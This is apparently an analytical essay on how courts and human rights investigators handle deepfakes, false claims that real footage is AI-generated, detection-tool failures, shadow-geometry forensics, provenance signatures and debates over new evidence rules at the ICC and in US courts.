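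The standards are written for investigators, so a bystander who records a shooting and sends the video privately to a lawyer does not violate the Protocol by failing to compute a hash. The Protocol also recognizes that poverty and discrimination affect what reaches the internet. Women who share a relative's phone, for instance, may not discuss sexual violence on it.

This is a reasonable answer on collection but a weaker one on verification. A judge is not obliged to be as flexible as the guidance, and the drafters note that collection methods affect how much weight judges give to evidence. A defense lawyer could use the list of best practices to attack whatever a small group left out. Deepfakes make this problem worse, because when somebody alleges that a video is synthetic, the steps a court is most likely to want, such as forensic examination and expert testimony, are the expensive ones.

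Defendants can also be short of resources. *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court* raises the concern that the expertise needed to analyze digital material may widen the gap between prosecution and defense. A defendant falsely incriminated by a deepfake would badly need that expertise. Freeman and Vazquez Llorente argue that the court's technology for handling digital evidence should be available to the defense and victims' lawyers as well as prosecutors.

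Groups with few resources can still achieve a lot with video. In her launch speech, Matheson described a network of 800 volunteer lawyers in Nigeria who searched protesters' social media posts for footage that would clear people the police had falsely accused. The lawyers had freed 337 people by then. They were presenting videos to the authorities to secure releases, however, whereas a war crimes prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

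## Generative AI, denial and the courts, 2023 to 2026

The Center's staff have published little about deepfakes since generative AI came into wide use. Koenig's 2019 essay still seems to be the Center's only publication devoted to them, and no new edition of the Berkeley Protocol or *Digital Witness* appears to cover AI-generated material. In *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* (2024), Koenig wrote one sentence on the problem, warning that online material may be out of context, modified or entirely AI-generated, and then repeated the Protocol's advice on verification. In an interview for the "Exhibit X" series of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she also discussed synthetic media in court.

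In the ethics essay, Koenig observes that publishing the exact spot where someone stood to film a video builds confidence in an investigation but can expose that person to retaliation. Public suspicion of AI makes this dilemma worse, because the details most likely to persuade a skeptic are often the ones that could identify the person who filmed.

Guillen Torres Sepulveda, an investigations specialist at the Center, has written about investigators' own use of AI. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum (2025), in *Symposium on Open Source Investigation Labs*, advise against relying on generative AI in work that others must be able to repeat, since the same input can produce different outputs. But they also suggest using it, openly, to sharpen blurry images from conflict areas and reconstruct missing parts. This is risky for evidence because a model that sharpens a face adds detail the camera never recorded,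 and a defense lawyer could truthfully tell the court that AI had altered the picture.

### Genuine images called fake

On February 28, 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labeled the photograph AI-generated. They write that later verification confirmed it was authentic, but they do not describe the checks. Koenig's methods would suit such a picture, because comparing satellite images from before and after the burials should reveal the new graves.

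The people who called the photograph fake distrusted the government that posted it, which had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. People usually associate Chesney and Citron's liar's dividend with a guilty person denying a video, but these doubts came from people who had no part in bombing the school. Those responsible for the strike could benefit from the doubts without saying anything.

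Alimardani and Rigot also describe Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered text on his blanket was garbled, and he spent hours insisting that he existed. Garbled text is a real forensic clue, but his accusers did not consider an innocent explanation. The blanket was real, and misspelled English is common on mass-produced textiles.

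*Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a vice presidential candidate in Ghana who dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The video showed a large crowd and a sign language interpreter from several camera angles, which anlen, who works on AI detection at WITNESS, considered almost impossible to fake at the time. Experts working with WITNESS confirmed that the video was authentic but found it hard to present evidence for this. The camera angles would be weaker evidence now that AI can generate matching views of one scene.

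Such denials seem to be increasing. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, write that false claims that real content is AI-generated are rising faster than AI manipulation itself. They base this on WITNESS's casework and give no figures.

### Detection tools in the field

WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups send it suspicious material, and volunteer forensic experts analyze it. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give reliable results in 36% of the Force's cases. Of all the cases, 64% were audio recordings, 31% videos and 5% images. By region, 30% came from Africa, 28% each from Asia and Europe, and 14% from Latin America.

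The cases date from March 2023 to April 2025, according to anlen and Wojciak's *TRIED*. WITNESS gives percentages but no total, and GIJN reported that the pilot project used about 40 experts to analyze dozens of clips, so the 36% may be based on fairly few cases. People also tend to ask for help with difficult clips, so the figure is a poor guide to online media in general. But it is relevant to war crimes investigators, who would also consult an expert mainly about difficult clips.

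Poor quality, heavy compression, background noise and unrepresentative training data were among the most common problems in detection. In Sudan, a leaked walkie-talkie recording allegedly captured military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. This is the kind of linkage evidence that prosecutors most want, but the detectors could not assess it because their developers had not trained them on radio transmissions. Wojciak and anlen explain that many video detectors are similarly ineffective on footage of explosions or fires because developers built them to analyze faces. One clip of an Israeli strike in Tehran was a recording of a monitor playing CCTV footage, so it had lost its metadata and many of the traces a detector needs.

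Detectors also flag genuine footage as AI-generated. In Georgia, this happened to a video submitted as evidence against protesters because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a key area. Lawyers routinely mark up exhibits this way, so investigators should test the unmarked original.

#### Why most flagged clips may be real

False alarms matter most when fakes are rare. Suppose that 5% of the clips in an archive are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 10% of the real clips. The numbers are illustrative. For 1,000 clips, they give these results:

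| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Real | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged clips, about 32%, are fake. An investigator who discarded every flagged clip would lose 95 genuine recordings to remove 45 fakes. If half the archive were fake, the same detector's flags would be right 90% of the time, so an investigator needs a rough idea of how common fakes are to interpret a flag.

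Before the test, the odds that a clip is fake are 1 to 19. The detector is nine times as likely to flag a fake as a real clip, so a flag raises the odds to 9 to 19. A flag from a second, equally accurate detector would raise them to 81 to 19, an 81% chance that the clip is fake, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. Two detectors that both struggle with compressed video will often be wrong about the same clips. A witness or a satellite image is less likely to fail for the same reason as a detector, which is a good reason to use the mixture of evidence Koenig recommends. Zarmsky, Koenig and McDermott (2024) wrote in *Open-source imagery is transforming investigations of international crimes* that no single method or tool is enough and that investigators cannot rely solely on AI to tell what is real.

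### Human examiners and the geometry of shadows

Trained people can still do better than free tools, at least on still images. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly available tools on 250 images. Three were forensic programs that produce visual maps for an expert to interpret, and three were AI classifiers that return a verdict and a confidence score. The forensic programs caught most fakes but raised many false alarms, while the classifiers raised fewer false alarms but missed more fakes. Two investigators with law enforcement experience, who judged the images without knowing which were fake, substantially outperformed all six tools.

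Two professionals cannot represent judges, jurors or the public. The test also used no video, and some of its fakes came from older generators, such as StyleGAN3 and Midjourney version 6. About 60% of the images were fake, a much higher share than an investigator would expect in most archives.

Hany Farid of Berkeley's School of Information uses tests based on the geometry of a scene. GovTech's *Keeping Deepfakes Out of Court May Take Shared Effort* reports that he told an American Bar Association webinar in early 2024 that AI often gets shadows wrong. In sunlight, a straight line from the tip of a shadow through the tip of the object that cast it leads to the sun. Apart from lens distortion, a camera records straight lines as straight lines, so an examiner can draw a line on the picture from the tip of a lamppost's shadow to the top of the lamppost, and do the same for a gas pump and a man's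 head. If the sun is in front of the camera, all the lines should meet at one point, which may be outside the frame. If the sun is behind the camera, they meet at the point opposite the sun, and if it is exactly to one side, they are parallel in the picture. When the man's line misses the point where the others meet, his shadow was not cast by the same sun as the other shadows.

This test does not require knowing the date or place, unlike the shadow check in Koenig's 2019 essay. It also works fairly well after compression, since it uses only the positions of objects. But the examiner has to match each shadow to the part of the object that cast it, which is difficult when shadows are soft, and at night there may be several lamps. A face swap would pass the test, and newer generators may make fewer of these mistakes than those Farid was discussing. Farid has a similar test for parallel lines,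 such as the edges of a road, which should converge on a single vanishing point.

Farid said that a good analyst has dozens of techniques, but that the work takes time and experts are scarce. This is a serious limitation for a court with thousands of videos.

### Provenance data and the burden of proof

Another approach is to record where a file came from when someone creates it. A camera or phone app notes the time, place and device and adds a cryptographic signature. This signed information, called provenance data, is attached to the file and also records later edits. If someone changes the file without recording the edit, the signature no longer matches. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a common standard for such data. The eyeWitness app does something similar for people documenting abuses, and courts have already accepted its footage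 in criminal trials, according to Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI*.

A valid signature, like a matching hash value, does not show that the events were real, because a camera can sign a recording of actors or of a screen playing a deepfake. Most footage will lack a signature for years. Farid expects adoption to be slow because people keep old phones, and platforms often remove signatures.

Judges may come to treat missing provenance data as suspicious. In *Old Doubts, New Doubts*, McDermott, Queener and Simon fear that a very high standard would return control over evidence to institutions that courts already tend to believe, such as the police. Queener and Simon work at the Starling Lab, which promotes technical methods for authenticating files, so they are warning about the possible effects of tools they support.

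Nigerian protesters faced a similar burden before generative AI was common. On October 20, 2020, security forces fired on unarmed demonstrators at the Lekki Toll Gate, and a musician known as DJ Switch livestreamed the shooting on Instagram. The information minister accused her of spreading fake news, and the government claimed nobody had died. Hamilton and Okeowo describe activists in *Digital Evidence* (2025) who had plenty of footage but lacked the skills to defend it. Many felt vindicated only when CNN corroborated their videos about a month later.

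Hamilton and Okeowo argue that standards designed to satisfy international judges have moved expertise away from the communities that record abuses. They worry that AI detection technology will do the same. They think these communities mostly need basic skills, such as reverse image search, and tools in their own languages. Some groups have told them that advanced AI visualizations make audiences more suspicious.

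They also describe a case in which geolocation failed. Myanmar's military had bulldozed Rohingya villages and built on the land, and online maps used the government's names for the places. Even archivists born there had trouble finding their villages on a map. People who remembered the sites had to visit them and send back coordinates. An expert working remotely might have taken the failed satellite match as a sign of forgery, although the crime itself was part of the reason the match failed.

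### How ICC judges approach the problem

The Center's main contribution to the courts in this period is *Evaluating digital open source imagery* (McDermott Rees, Murray and colleagues, 2024), a guide for judges released in May 2024. Koenig and Freeman are two of its ten authors, and WITNESS lists itself and the Center among the organizations that developed it. The guide explains how to assess an image's authenticity, metadata, source, location and time. It is a practical response to the worry Koenig and Freeman raised in 2022 about judges deferring to experts.

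Yvonne McDermott Rees, who also publishes as Yvonne McDermott, leads Swansea University's TRUE project, which studies how deepfakes affect trust in user-generated evidence. For the project, McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026), in *New evidence, new challenges*, interviewed 11 sitting ICC judges and one recently retired one between October 2022 and March 2025. Three of the 12 had not previously heard the word "deepfake," and two of those learned it from the paperwork for the interview.

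The judges generally expected fakes to reach the court but did not think lawyers could get real evidence excluded just by alleging that AI was involved. One said a challenger would need a reasonable basis for claiming someone had tampered with a video. The judges relied heavily on lawyers not to submit fakes and to challenge suspicious material from the other side. They differed on who should prove authenticity. One placed the burden on the party offering the video, while another thought demanding proof for footage that nobody disputed would waste time. Only one of the 12 judges wanted new admissibility rules.

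Their confidence has some support in court cases. In *Al Hassan*, a case about crimes in Mali decided in 2024, the defense challenged videos that the prosecution had not formally authenticated. The judges accepted them because a witness and a geolocation expert identified the same locations, another expert analyzed the dates in the metadata, and authenticated videos showed similar scenes. Koenig recommends much the same combination of evidence. Unlike the Al-Werfalli videos, these had faced a defense challenge at trial.

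The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in 2022, in a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia. Russia pointed out that a soldier's photograph existed in two versions, only one of which showed the number on a tank, and alleged further signs of possible fakery. The soldier had replaced the picture on his own profile with the edited version. The court held that "potential" fakery fell well short of showing that the photograph was fabricated.

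But none of this evidence came from current generators, and the interviews ended before the video models of late 2025 appeared. One judge told the interviewers that videos from Ukraine would need more rigorous checks than phone footage from Timbuktu. The interviewers reassured one worried judge that it would be rather difficult to make a very convincing deepfake of the kind of video the court sees. This may have affected that judge's answers, and the reassurance would be harder to give today.

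Courts have accepted the argument that a video uploaded soon after an event is unlikely to have been manipulated, but that argument is now weaker. In a Dutch war crimes case, an investigator testified that the short time between the events and the YouTube uploads left little opportunity for manipulation. The judge in a 2022 mock hearing on a video of an airstrike in Yemen reasoned similarly. This made sense when a convincing fake took days of skilled work, but a current model can generate a clip in minutes. A quick upload is still useful for ruling out footage recycled from a later event.

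### The American debate over a new rule

In the United States, Riana Pfefferkorn has argued that the existing rules of evidence are adequate. Courts have long dealt with forged letters and doctored photographs by letting each side challenge the other's evidence, and a higher standard for video could also exclude genuine recordings. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, want judges to do more before a jury sees disputed material. They write in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (2025) that even computer scientists now find it nearly impossible to tell authentic content from fake.

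One draft amendment to the federal rules, Rule 901(c), would work in two steps. The party alleging a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that someone had fabricated the item with AI. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the current one. The first step would prevent lawyers from making unsupported allegations, and it resembles what the European court and the ICC judges already require. The second could exclude a genuine video from an anonymous witness, although geolocation and independent testimony would often be enough.

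According to the legal website Xira, a rules committee saw no need for new authenticity rules because so few deepfakes had turned up as evidence. Xira points out that this assumes courts had noticed and recorded them all. Allegations that evidence is fake have had little success. Guy Reffitt's lawyer suggested that evidence of Reffitt's part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol might be a deepfake, but the jury convicted him. In *United States v. Doolin*, the court admitted a video over a similar objection, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025).

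In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California civil case, the plaintiffs submitted a fake video of witness testimony. The video had a jarring cut, after which the person's movements repeated, according to Futurism's *Burden of Spoof*. Judge Victoria Kolakowski dismissed the case on September 9, 2025, without needing a new rule, and refused in November to reconsider. Because the fake was crude, the case is weak evidence that courts would catch a more convincing one.

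Much of the argument for stricter screening depends on how jurors behave. Grossman said in the same webinar as Farid that people who know a video may be fake still tend to adjust their memories to match it. The TRUE project is testing jurors more directly by showing groups of 12 people a full mock trial about an airstrike video and recording their deliberations. McDermott and colleagues reported in 2024 that the first seven groups had examined the video and the expert testimony rigorously, some for up to two hours, though the researchers had not yet analyzed the data in detail.
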